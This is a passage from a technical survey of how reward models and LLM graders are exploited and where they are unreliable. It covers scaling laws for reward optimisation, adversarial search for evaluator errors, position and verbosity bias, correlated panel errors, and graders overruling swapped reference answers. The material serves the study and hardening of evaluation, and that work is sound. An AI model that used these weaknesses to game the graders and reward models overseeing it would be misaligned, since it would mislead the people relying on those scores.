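The 2022 experiment showed that more training data helps but gave no simple law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of training comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K is larger than about ln M, further optimisation has no more information to draw on.

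The proof assumes, for simplicity, that every answer's true reward is an independent random draw. Knowing that one answer is good then reveals nothing about any other, so an evaluator can only recommend answers that appeared in its comparisons. The theory leaves out that real reward models generalise to new answers, whether well or badly, so it is a little surprising how well the formula fits them.

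To test this, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and sampled up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, a curve based on √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak true score and one based on ln M explained 99.0%, so these results hardly distinguish the two. The advantage of √ln M was clearer for the larger proxies. Curves proportional to M or √M fitted much worse. The pattern also held when noise reversed about a third of the preference labels.

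Such growth is very slow. If the peak were exactly proportional to √ln M, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 25%. The experiment also added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so it doesn't show the effect of collecting more labels on the same prompts. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, and they list policy training and human preferences as future work.

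Fresh comparisons from the optimised model should be worth more than additional old ones, since they cover the region where the proxy has become unreliable. Gao and colleagues calculate the benefit for reinforcement learning. If a developer covers a total distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each, the final true score rises by

β d ln k

compared with a single stage. With β = 0.25, d = 4 and four stages, this comes to about 1.4. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in each round and that the distances add up. It is a prediction, and the paper doesn't test it. Retraining also leaves the loss from random noise as it was.

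Fresh labels are much harder to get for some tasks than for others. In the shelf-life study, the known answers to the questions were enough to label every new comparison. For open-ended writing, people or another evaluator would have to judge the new answers in each round.

### One score per answer or a verdict per pair

How much an evaluator learns from its labels also depends on its form. A scalar reward model's scores imply a preference for every pair. An unrestricted pairwise model estimates the probability that A beats B separately for each pair, so it can represent cycles that scores cannot, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Formenti and colleagues argue that this flexibility can make the pairwise model easier to exploit.

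They consider K answers to one prompt, with n labels for each pair. The unrestricted estimator predicts each pair using only that pair's n labels. The scalar estimator computes an answer's score by pooling the labels from all K − 1 pairs that include it. The researchers derive an upper limit on the largest error across all pairs, which holds with a chosen probability. They use the largest error because optimisation selects for the worst mistakes. For 20 labels per pair and 95% probability, their formulas give the following limits.

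| Number of answers | Unrestricted estimator | Scalar estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.09 |

The ratio between the limits grows roughly with the square root of K. All this assumes that a single score per answer can reproduce the true preferences, as in the example, where the probability of preferring answer i to answer j is exactly ½ + rᵢ − rⱼ. If people instead prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with a probability of 70%, the scalar estimator will converge to 50% for every pair. It will remain wrong by 20 percentage points however many labels it receives, while the unrestricted estimator will approach the true probabilities.

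The argument also compares upper limits on error rather than measured errors, and its unrestricted estimator is a table of separate entries. A neural network that compares answers in pairs uses the same parameters for every pair, so it pools information too, as the update formula for training comparisons showed for reward models. The disadvantage of real pairwise evaluators may therefore be much smaller than √K.

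### Searching for errors before optimisation finds them

Formenti and colleagues mainly propose training language models to find an evaluator's errors, so that people can label those cases. They set this up as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. A "Leader" model answers a prompt, and a "Follower" model reads the answer and writes an alternative. The Follower is trained to make five separately trained preference models disagree about which answer is better, while the Leader is trained to prevent this.

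Disagreement among the five models is a useful but imperfect sign that their average prediction may be wrong. On held-out comparisons, the average prediction was right 92.0% of the time in the tenth of cases where the models disagreed least, and 59.4% of the time in the tenth where they disagreed most. A language model supplied the "true" preferences. This method can't detect mistakes that the models share, because they agree with each other when they make them.

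After training, 9.6% of the comparisons that the two players generated were both high in disagreement and wrongly judged, up from 4.4% for the untrained players. But labelling comparisons is more expensive than generating them. Among high-disagreement comparisons, 29.7% of the trained players' were errors, compared with about 44% of the untrained players', calculated from the published figures. A team with a fixed labelling budget might therefore find more errors by generating many comparisons with untrained players and labelling those with the most disagreement. The researchers leave open whether retraining an evaluator on such errors makes it harder to exploit.

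## How consistent are LLM graders when only irrelevant details change?

Suppose an LLM grader prefers answer A to answer B, then prefers B after a developer replaces the reference answer in the prompt. The new reference may have caused the change, but the verdict might also have changed if the developer had kept the old reference and rerun the prompt, swapped the order of A and B, or reworded the instruction. To measure the effect of a new reference set, the developer therefore needs to know how many verdicts change when the references stay the same.

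### Agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of a grader is its agreement with humans, the share of items on which both give the same verdict. Some of this agreement is due to chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the grader and the humans gave each verdict as often as they actually do, but independently of each other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

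Suppose humans and the grader each accept 90 of 100 answers and reject 10. Both accept the same 82 answers, but the grader rejects only 2 of the 10 that humans reject. They agree on 84% of the answers, but chance alone would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is 0.02/0.18, or about 0.11. If humans and the grader had each accepted 50 answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

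Kappa can also be low because most of the answers deserve the same rating. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) had graders score mostly human-written texts, nearly all of them good. A version of kappa for several raters fell towards zero even though raw agreement was substantial.

Published gaps between agreement and kappa also need careful reading. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 graders on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human verdicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with humans 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. The researchers attribute the gap to chance agreement, but with two equally common verdicts, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70. Their agreement figure excludes pairs that humans called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them, which probably explains much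 of the difference between 0.70 and 0.51.

### Repeats and reversals

Repeat consistency is the share of verdicts that stay the same when a grader receives the same prompt again. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four graders ten times on identical prompts. The model versions stayed fixed and the temperature was zero, a setting at which a language model should always choose its most probable next token. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts still flipped at a rate of about 5% on two benchmarks. Across graders and benchmarks, the rate ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%. Ayyagari suspects that the flips come from small rounding differences in how cloud servers process requests, but didn't test this.

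Verdicts flipped mostly on close calls. On items where Gemini's verdict ever changed, it changed about 40% of the time, so roughly one item in eight accounted for all the instability. Gemini's list of the top models was still the same in all ten runs, so a stable ranking is weak evidence that an individual verdict would stay the same if repeated.

A position reversal occurs when a grader changes its preferred answer because the two answers swap places. The reversal rate differs from position bias, the overall tendency to favour one position. If a grader picks whichever answer comes first in 10 of 100 pairs and whichever comes second in another 10, its reversal rate is 20% but its position bias is zero.

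A grader that gives the same verdict on every repeat can still reverse it when the two answers swap positions. For example, a grader that always picked the first answer would reverse every verdict. Norman and colleagues found milder cases in Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both scored above 0.95 on repeat reliability, but Qwen's choices deviated from an even split between positions by 19 percentage points and Gemini's by 13.

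### A larger or newer grader

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested what happens when a developer replaces the grader but keeps the answers the same. The eight main graders were four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax-M2. GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro served as comparisons.

| Dataset | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Qwen3, 32 billion | Best grader |
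|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar: 419 pairs with misleading answers | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% (GLM-5.1) |
| PandaLM: 894 pairs on varied tasks | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% (MiniMax-M2.7) |
| Chatbot Arena: 1,997 pairs with user votes | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% (mimo-v2-pro) |
| Judge's Verdict: 200 technical answers, marked on three levels | 59.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% (GLM-5.1) |

The large Qwen model was much more accurate than the small one on LLMBar but no better on PandaLM. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only statistically significant gains from a step up in Qwen size were from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. No MiniMax release brought a significant gain over the previous one.

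Swapping the answers on LLMBar made the smallest Qwen model reverse 32.0% of its verdicts and the MiniMax models reverse 11.7–14.7%. Another test used harmless padding text to measure verbosity bias, the tendency to prefer longer answers whatever their content. The bias rate was 54.7% for the smallest Qwen model and about 13% for MiniMax. Across the eight graders, the more accurate ones tended to reverse fewer verdicts (a correlation of −0.96), though this comes from one dataset and two model families.

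Norman and colleagues report almost no verbosity bias in any of their 21 graders. The two findings needn't conflict, because they correlated verdicts with natural differences in answer length rather than padding the answers.

### Why a panel adds so little

Taking a majority vote among several graders can make verdicts more reliable, but graders tend to fail on the same items, which limits the gain. If three graders were each right 80% of the time and made their errors independently, the majority would be right 89.6% of the time.

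Yang and colleagues measure how much graders' errors coincide with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the graders are always right or wrong together. In their model, each item has its own probability of a correct verdict, drawn from a beta distribution whose spread depends on ρ. With ρ = 0.7, the majority verdict of the three graders would be right only 80.5% of the time.

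Each panel consisted of several samples from the same grader at a higher temperature. On LLMBar, ρ was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen panels and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax panels. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. This is an odd example, because when a grader is wrong more often than right, adding independent votes would make the majority vote less accurate.

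Their prediction errors are more convincing. Predictions of panel accuracy that assumed the graders' errors were independent were typically off by 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM. The formula with ρ cut these gaps to 0.8 and 0.4. Panels of different models also did worse than independence predicts, so mixing model families doesn't remove the shared errors.

Repeated votes reduce random noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) estimates that a benchmark of 100 questions contains about 14 wrong pairwise outcomes with a single run and about 5 with an 11-run majority. "Wrong" here presumably means different from the grader's usual verdict, since the study is about a grader's consistency with itself. If the usual verdict is mistaken, voting can't correct it.

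Some reversals may be ordinary instability, and the error correlations can be used to estimate how many. Two verdicts on the same prompt differ with probability 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ), where p is the accuracy and ρ is the error correlation. For the smallest Qwen model this is less than 3%, so position accounts for nearly all of its 32% reversal rate. For a MiniMax model with an assumed accuracy of 80%, it is about 10%, close to the measured reversal rate. The higher temperature probably inflates the 10% estimate, but a MiniMax reversal is still clearly weaker evidence of a position effect than a reversal by the smallest Qwen model.

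### Which verdicts can one trust?

Swapping the two answers in a pair helps identify doubtful verdicts. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four graders' verdicts matched the reference label on 60–69% of pairs where the verdict stayed the same after a swap, and on 47–51% of pairs where it reversed.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate the risk that a panel's majority verdict on a single item is wrong, without using human labels. Five open models judged each item from LLMBar, and each of 200 pairs from another benchmark, LLMEval², under six conditions, giving 30 judgements per item. The conditions combined two answer orders with three rubrics: a standard one, a strict one, and one with an instruction to check the evidence first.

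From each judgement, the researchers took the probability p that the grader gave to answer A. Their model splits its log-odds into parts:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a·q + b + d + e + noise.

The item's own contribution is q, the preference that the panel shares. The number a describes how strongly a grader follows that preference, and b is its general leaning towards A. A change of order or rubric shifts all graders by d and the individual grader by a further e. To check a grader, the method estimates q from the other four and predicts what this grader should have answered. It then computes three warning signs:

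- uncertainty, which is high when the average predicted probability is close to 50%;
- mismatch, which is high when a grader's confidence departs from the prediction or is itself low;
- sensitivity, which is high when a new order or rubric would shift the predicted probability a lot.

Each sign becomes a percentile between 0 and 1 relative to other items, and the risk score is

1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3).

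For one LLMBar item, the percentiles were 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75, which gives a risk of 0.79. The panel had voted three to two for the wrong answer.

On LLMBar, the majority verdict was wrong on 37.1% of test items overall and on 23.8% of the half with the lowest risk scores. On LLMEval², the figures were 21.0% and 16.0%. A randomly chosen wrong verdict had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one in 65% of cases on LLMBar and 63% on LLMEval², compared with 50% for guessing. The score did better than simpler measures of disagreement, but the margins are small and the test sets contained only 83 and 40 items. The score can help decide which verdicts a person should check first, but it doesn't guarantee that the rest are right.

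The sensitivity sign applies the average effect of each change to an item's estimated preference, so it mostly picks out close calls. It doesn't show whether the panel reversed its verdict on that item. Ba and colleagues also collected no identical repeats, and their graders answered with a single token. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, show that reading a verdict from the first token can exaggerate position effects. On 924 pairs where the grader would not have started with a verdict, this method gave a reversal rate of 89.7%, compared with 47.5% when the grader wrote out its response.

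### Prompt language and irrelevant images

Mehrabi and colleagues varied the prompt while keeping the graded texts the same. They tested four open models with each of nine prompting strategies, such as asking for reasoning first or giving the grader a professional role, in 27 languages. The choice of grader explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, the strategy explained 1.2%, and the interaction between the two explained 5.6%. A prompt that helps one grader may therefore have no effect on another or make it worse.

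The clearest case was translating the instructions and rubric into the language of the text. On a scale from 1 to 5, this raised the average score given by Gemma 3 by 0.83 and lowered those given by Aya Expanse by 0.32 and the two Qwen models by 0.20 and 0.10. The average change across all four graders was only about +0.05, which could be mistaken for no effect. However, Gemma gave unusually low scores with the plain English prompt, and most of the other strategies raised its scores too. Native speakers checked only some of the translations, so poor wording may explain part of the drop for Aya.

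*It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful study to imitate when testing reference sets, although it tests images. In it, 13 vision-language models labelled phrases such as "kick the bucket" as literal or figurative on a four-level scale. The sentence alone determined the correct label, but an image that fitted the sentence changed 20.5% of labels, and one that showed the opposite meaning changed 19.4%.

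As a control, the researchers kept the image and deleted the instruction to ignore it, which changed 11.6% of labels. So roughly half of the 20% might come from sensitivity to any edit of the prompt. The image's content seems to have mattered little, since only 37% of the label changes between the two images went towards the meaning shown.

Average agreement with human labels hardly changed. It was 54.4% without an image, 53.7% with a fitting image and 54.7% with a misleading one, because gains on some items cancelled losses on others. A developer who looked only at this average would have concluded that the images had no effect.

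### What a control condition must contain

A test of a new reference answer must use the same items, grader version and instructions in every run. Three kinds of run can then be compared with the original verdicts.

| Run | What differs from the original prompt | What the changed verdicts show |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Nothing | Ordinary instability |
| Neutral edit | The old reference answer in other words | Instability plus sensitivity to wording |
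| Test | A new reference answer | All of this plus any effect of the new content |

If 50 of 1,000 verdicts change on a repeat, 120 change after the neutral edit, and 180 change with the new reference answer, then the new content accounts for a net 60 changes (180 minus 120). With 100 items, the same rates would give 12 and 18 changes, a difference that could easily be chance. If the original prompt has no reference answer, the neutral edit should add a passage of similar length that carries no information about the correct verdict, because extra text alone may change verdicts, as the images did.

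Ayyagari recommends at least five repeats. The control should also use the same task as the test. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found that swapping the parties in legal cases changed 11.2–57.8% of outcomes, but it measured ordinary consistency on prompts that left out the parties' arguments. Those prompts may be easier or harder to judge consistently.

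Experimenters should present the answers in both orders in every run, because a new reference answer could change a grader's position bias as well as its judgement of quality. They also need to count unreadable outputs separately. In a side experiment by Yang and colleagues, two graders debated each answer pair, and the software recorded an unreadable opening verdict as a vote for A. Accuracy rose by up to 31.7 points, but because of this recording rule, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the debate.

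Results should list changes towards and away from the human verdict separately, so that they don't cancel out. It also helps to decide in advance how large an effect would matter. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) subtracts the changes expected by chance and uses a margin of 5 verdicts per 100, because almost all its tests would otherwise count as a bias. Averaged over its twelve tests, the median LLM grader from 2026 changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance.

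## What happens when the reference answers or graded examples in the prompt change?

A reference answer is supposed to determine what counts as correct. If the owner of a quiz changes the official answer to a question, a grader that follows its instructions should accept the new answer and reject the old one. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 LLM graders do this.

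They took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets (NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ) and 452 from a fourth, FreshQA. For each question they replaced the official answer with a wrong one. A "random swap" used an answer of the same type from another question, such as a person for a person. In a "plausible swap", GPT-5 wrote a mistake that someone might make. They also generated a full-sentence candidate answer for each reference.

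One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The official answer is the tiger Shere Khan, and a random swap replaced him with the actor Bing Russell. This gives four cases to grade.

| Reference in the prompt | Candidate answer | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Accept |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Reject |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Reject |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Accept |

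"Correct" here means that an answer matches the reference, so grading doesn't require knowledge of the book. But when GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning for the last case, it noted that the reference was wrong, gave Shere Khan as the right answer and rejected the candidate answer.

In the random-swap tests, every grader was at least 92% accurate with the original references. Swapping them reduced accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 35–58% for 11 of the 13 graders, when guessing would give 50%. Most of the SciQ losses are far too large to be explained by variation between repeated runs. Losses on PopQA were smaller, at 0.4 to 27 percentage points, and plausible swaps usually reduced accuracy less than random ones.

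### Ignoring the reference, or combining it with knowledge?

Lee and colleagues conclude that graders disregard the reference and rely on what they already know, but their detailed results are more varied. The table shows which answers some of the graders accepted on SciQ after a random swap.

| Grader | Accepted the answer that matched the reference | Accepted the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal: uses only the reference | 100% | 0% |
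| Uses only its own (correct) knowledge | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking version | 92.7% | 76.0% |

Llama comes closest of these graders to ignoring the reference. GPT-4o rejected almost everything, as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge, while Qwen-3-4B accepted almost everything, as if agreeing with either were enough. Their accuracies are similar (50% and 58%), but on a benchmark with outdated reference answers, GPT-4o would tend to mark models too low and Qwen-3-4B too high.

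GPT-5 is an exception to the paper's statement that all graders lose substantial accuracy, since it lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset. Size alone doesn't explain this, because larger Llama and Qwen models were not consistently better than smaller ones. Training to reason may partly explain it. On SciQ, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model lost 49.3 points in its ordinary version and 13.8 in its thinking version. But the 4-billion-parameter model lost 44.3 points in its ordinary version and 40.0 in its thinking version, so training to reason isn't enough by itself to prevent large losses.

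Two results support the view that the grader's own knowledge causes the conflict. Replacing the reference answer with a famous person's name, such as Elizabeth II, did more harm than replacing it with an obscure one. Replacing the reference also did more harm for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, about which a grader presumably has weaker beliefs.

In the most direct test, the researchers used only questions that the grader had answered differently from the dataset, and replaced the reference with the grader's answer. Accuracy was nearly the same with either reference. The researchers interpret this as proof that graders can follow a reference that matches their own answer. But the original reference contradicts the grader on these questions, so a grader that relied on its own knowledge should have been less accurate with the original. Perhaps the grader had low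 confidence in many of its answers, or both answers were acceptable. In one case, the dataset's word for the separation of church and state was "separationism" and GPT-4o's was "secularism".

### Telling the grader to follow the reference

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. The table shows how many points of accuracy it lost when the reference changed.

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
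|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Instruction to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Graded examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning, with a majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

The direct instruction reduced the loss in every test, but much of it remained. Reasoning reduced the loss from plausible swaps on all four datasets. With random swaps, it increased the loss on every dataset except PopQA. The team read 50 cases that GPT-4o had judged correctly without reasoning but incorrectly with it. In all 50, GPT-4o had used its own knowledge to overrule the reference. This explains the new errors but doesn't show how common they are, because the team picked cases where reasoning did harm.

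Whether overruling a reference is a fault depends on what the grader is used for. A developer who suspects errors in a benchmark might find it useful that GPT-4o detects them. But the developer can't tell from a verdict of "incorrect" alone whether the answer or the reference is wrong, so they would have to ask the grader about the reference separately.

### When the reference is only one of many good answers

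Even a correct reference can mislead a grader. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for factual errors in summaries of news articles. Human annotators had already labelled each summary sentence as faithful to the article or not. The researchers varied what they gave the grader alongside the summary. One option was a human-written reference summary of the same article.

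| Shown with the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| Article | 0.769 | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wrong sentences that the grader flags and the share of correct sentences that it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5. The difference between 0.552 and 0.565 is within the noise, so the reference alone was about as useful as no context. Adding the reference to the article removed most of the article's benefit. Two further runs gave almost the same scores for both reference conditions.

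Kumar and colleagues' explanation is that good summaries select different facts. Suppose an article reports that a mayor resigned on Tuesday after a dispute over housing. The reference mentions the resignation and the dispute, while the summary being graded mentions the resignation and the day. The day is correct, but a grader that checks it against the reference will find no support for it. They also suggest that the grader relies on the reference even when it has the article, because comparing two short texts is easier than finding the right passage in a long one. They present this as an interpretation, not a measurement.

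On questions with a single correct answer, the result reversed and the reference helped. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 500 pairs of correct and invented answers from HaluEval, a collection of questions with supporting text. Balanced accuracy was 0.645 when the grader saw only the question and the answer, 0.852 with the supporting text and 0.919 with the reference answer. Adding the reference to the supporting text raised accuracy by 0.051. The researchers conclude that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and harms when it gives one of many.

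This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it has gaps. A correct answer in HaluEval repeats the reference, so recognising it takes little judgement, and the grader wrongly flagged only 4.4% of correct answers. The share of invented answers it caught is a fairer measure, at 88.2% with the reference and 85.0% with the supporting text. The news and question-answering tasks also differ in more than the number of acceptable answers, because the grader searches a text for errors in the news task but judges a short answer as a whole in the other. The evidence also comes from only one grader, and the question-answering test was exploratory.

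The baseline of 0.645 is also unusually low. When the researchers removed the question and showed only the answer, balanced accuracy rose by 0.145, to about 0.79. Gemini flagged 54% of correct answers with the question and 20% without it. The researchers suspect that the question led the grader to generate its own answer and use that as a reference, which would fit Lee and colleagues' findings. However, the wording of the two prompts also differed.

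As a control, Kumar and colleagues also gave the grader irrelevant passages. The grader was checking answers that a system had written from retrieved passages, and the researchers replaced those passages with ones of similar length from another question. The grader then found 76% of real errors, compared with 61% without any passages, but its false alarms also rose, from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Irrelevant passages would therefore seem to help if only the errors found were counted. With the right passages, the grader found 92% of errors and raised 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer.

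### Matching the reference or learning from it

A developer can tell a grader to prefer the answer most similar to the reference, or to treat the reference as an example of the attributes a good answer has. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of these two instructions. Eleven open models chose between pairs of answers from five datasets with human preferences, and GPT-4o wrote the references for most of them.

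With the similarity prompt, RefMatch, the grader chooses the answer closer to the reference in meaning and style. The quality prompt, RefEval, presents the reference as a successful answer and lists criteria such as factual accuracy and brevity. The grader then chooses the candidate that better follows the instruction. The table gives average accuracy over the eleven graders.

| Dataset | No reference | Similarity prompt | Quality prompt |
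|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, natural pairs | 83.4% | 84.6% | 86.8% |
| LLMBar, misleading pairs | 67.8% | 74.1% | 74.9% |
| MT-Bench | 70.9% | 76.3% | 76.7% |
| InstruSum (summaries) | 71.0% | 72.9% | 74.5% |
| HREF (varied instructions) | 75.4% | 80.4% | 82.7% |
| Average | 73.7% | 77.7% | 79.1% |

Similarity alone brought 4.0 of the 5.4 points that the quality prompt gained. The remaining 1.4 points are statistically significant. They measure what explicit criteria add to matching, rather than the value of attributes over similarity, because RefEval also tells the grader to check how closely each answer matches the reference and to discourage content that goes beyond it.

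The pairs don't separate the two ways of judging very well either. If the reference is good, the better candidate usually resembles it more, so judging by similarity and judging by quality give the same verdict. The logic of the partial exposure test requires pairs in which the better answer is unlike the reference and the worse one is close to it, for example a copy with one crucial number changed. Few of the misleading LLMBar pairs are likely to fit, because their worse answers look attractive but typically don't do what the instruction asks, so they will rarely resemble a reference that does.

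Reference answers helped weak graders most. Mistral-7B improved from 61.2% to 69.6% with the quality prompt, while Llama-3.1-70B improved only from 85.6% to 85.9% and Qwen-2.5-14B got slightly worse. GPT-4o's answer presumably gives a weak grader information that a strong grader already has.

References also improved accuracy on summaries here, by 3.5 points, but they didn't help in the news experiment. The type of verdict may explain the difference. A grader that chooses between two summaries only has to decide which is better, even if both leave out some of the reference's content or add their own. A grader that checks each sentence for errors needs a cut-off, and it may wrongly mark a sentence as an error because the reference doesn't cover it.

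Shi and colleagues also used references to train language models, which gives another way to examine similarity. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate answers from DeepSeek-V3, then trained it further on preferences from different evaluators. They measured the model's success with AlpacaEval, in which an LLM grader compares a model's answers with GPT-4's.

| Source of the preferences | AlpacaEval score |
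|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 53.9 |
| ROUGE: words and word pairs shared with the reference | 56.4 |
| BERTScore: similarity between words' hidden representations | 58.8 |
| The model itself as grader, no reference | 67.5 |
| The model itself as grader, quality prompt with reference | 73.1 |

Simple similarity measures were much less useful than a grader without a reference. The experiment didn't include a model trained with the similarity prompt, so it can't show whether an LLM grader that only matches answers would share this weakness.

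Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) found in *JudgeLM* that graders fine-tuned without reference answers did poorly when the prompt contained one, and that graders fine-tuned with references did poorly without them. To address this, they trained on prompts with references but removed the reference from some at random. The models date from 2023, but a developer who adds references to a fine-tuned grader's prompt could face the same problem.

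### What a grader can pick up from a graded example

A graded example guides the grader less directly than a reference answer does, because the answer in it belongs to another question. The simplest thing a grader can do is copy the labels. If three of four examples end in "accept", it accepts more answers, good and bad alike. A scored example can also shift the scale, so that a grader that has seen a mediocre answer marked 4 gives other mediocre answers 4 instead of 6. Developers usually hope that the grader learns a standard, such as the rule that a brief refusal is the best reply to a dangerous request, and applies it to new cases. This would be learning an attribute from context, which Chan and colleagues tested with labelled shapes.

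Each of these effects changes the grader's verdicts differently. If the grader copies the labels in the examples, its acceptance rate rises but it gets no better at telling good answers from bad. If it shifts its whole scale uniformly, the scores change but the rankings stay the same. If it learns a standard from the examples, its verdicts should improve on cases where that standard matters, and the improvement should depend on the example verdicts being right.

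### When most examples end in "accept"

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested whether an LLM grader copies the verdicts in its graded examples. Llama-3.1-8B judged answers to questions about short videos from text alone: the question, a reference answer, the answer under review and four graded examples. The researchers drew five sets of examples with no overlap and used four of the sets to study the balance of verdicts. They kept the same 200 answers from NExT-QA, a video dataset, and compared the grader's verdicts with a human consensus, which accepted 56.5% of the answers. An LLM settled cases where the two human annotators disagreed.

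The last two columns follow from the published error counts.

| Verdicts in the four examples | Accepted overall | Of answers humans accepted | Of answers humans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accept, 3 reject | 58.0% | 73% | 38% |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (first set) | 55.5% | 63% | 46% |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (second set) | 55.0% | 68% | 38% |
| 3 accept, 1 reject | 86.0% | 94% | 76% |

With three accepting examples, the grader accepted far more answers, both correct and wrong, but got no better at telling them apart, as one would expect if it were copying the examples' labels. Raw agreement with humans does not show this change. It was 63.5% with this set and between 59.0% and 68.5% with the others, because the extra correct acceptances offset many of the extra wrong ones.

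The same example sets, though drawn from the first dataset, had a similar effect on a second, MSVD-QA. Humans accepted 63.5% of its answers. The grader accepted 83.0% when most of the examples showed accepted answers and 64.0% when most showed rejected ones.

If the grader were simply copying the verdicts in its examples, three rejecting examples should have lowered acceptance, but they didn't on either dataset. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the grader already leans towards accepting, so accepting examples add to this tendency while rejecting ones only offset it. Their figures offer little support for this, since with balanced examples the grader's acceptance rate was within 2.5 points of the human rate, sometimes above and sometimes below. They didn't record the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", which would have tested this explanation directly.

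The evidence for the jump also comes from a single set of four examples, which differed from the other sets in its kinds of question. The researchers argue that question type affected accuracy too little to explain a jump of 20 to 30 points. That is probably right, but something else about those four examples could still have caused it.

With only one example, acceptance on the full NExT-QA test ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% across the five sets, which shows how much such peculiarities can matter. In the four sets compared by label, acceptance averaged 61.0% with an accepting example and 55.9% with a rejecting one, a much smaller difference. The model that wrote the answers also saw the examples in these runs, so part of the variation may come from the answers. Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing the verdicts and averaging over at least four sets of examples.

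### One example with a score

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) used examples with scores instead of verdicts. GPT-5.4 scored four answers to each question from 1 to 10, each in a separate call, and a result counted as correct only if the right answer alone received the highest score. For calibration, the researchers added one example to the prompt, consisting of an answer to a different question and its score. GPT-5.4 had assigned that score itself, so the example contained no outside opinion about what a good answer deserves.

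| Calibration example | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| A correct answer, same category | 72.4% |
| An incorrect answer, same category | 73.8% |
| An answer from a different category | 72.4% |

A fourth version, with one correct and one incorrect answer, brought a similarly small gain. The margin of error on the baseline is 2.1 points, so some of these gains may be due to chance.

An example from another category, such as a safety question before a mathematics problem, helped as much as a correct answer from the same category. Lail and Markham therefore attribute the benefit to more consistent use of the scoring scale rather than to anything the grader learned about the category. Shifting every score by the same amount wouldn't change the winner, so the example must also have made the separate scores more consistent with each other or reduced ties, which occurred in 20.4% of baseline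 cases.

The results of averaging eight marks per answer support this reading. Averaging raised accuracy to 81.5% and cut ties to 4.5%, and the calibration examples then changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. If the examples had taught the grader something about quality, some of their benefit should have remained. A one-sentence criterion in the prompt, such as an instruction to check that mathematical steps are valid, added 3.0 points with a single mark and still added 2.1 points with eight.

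### Can examples teach a standard?

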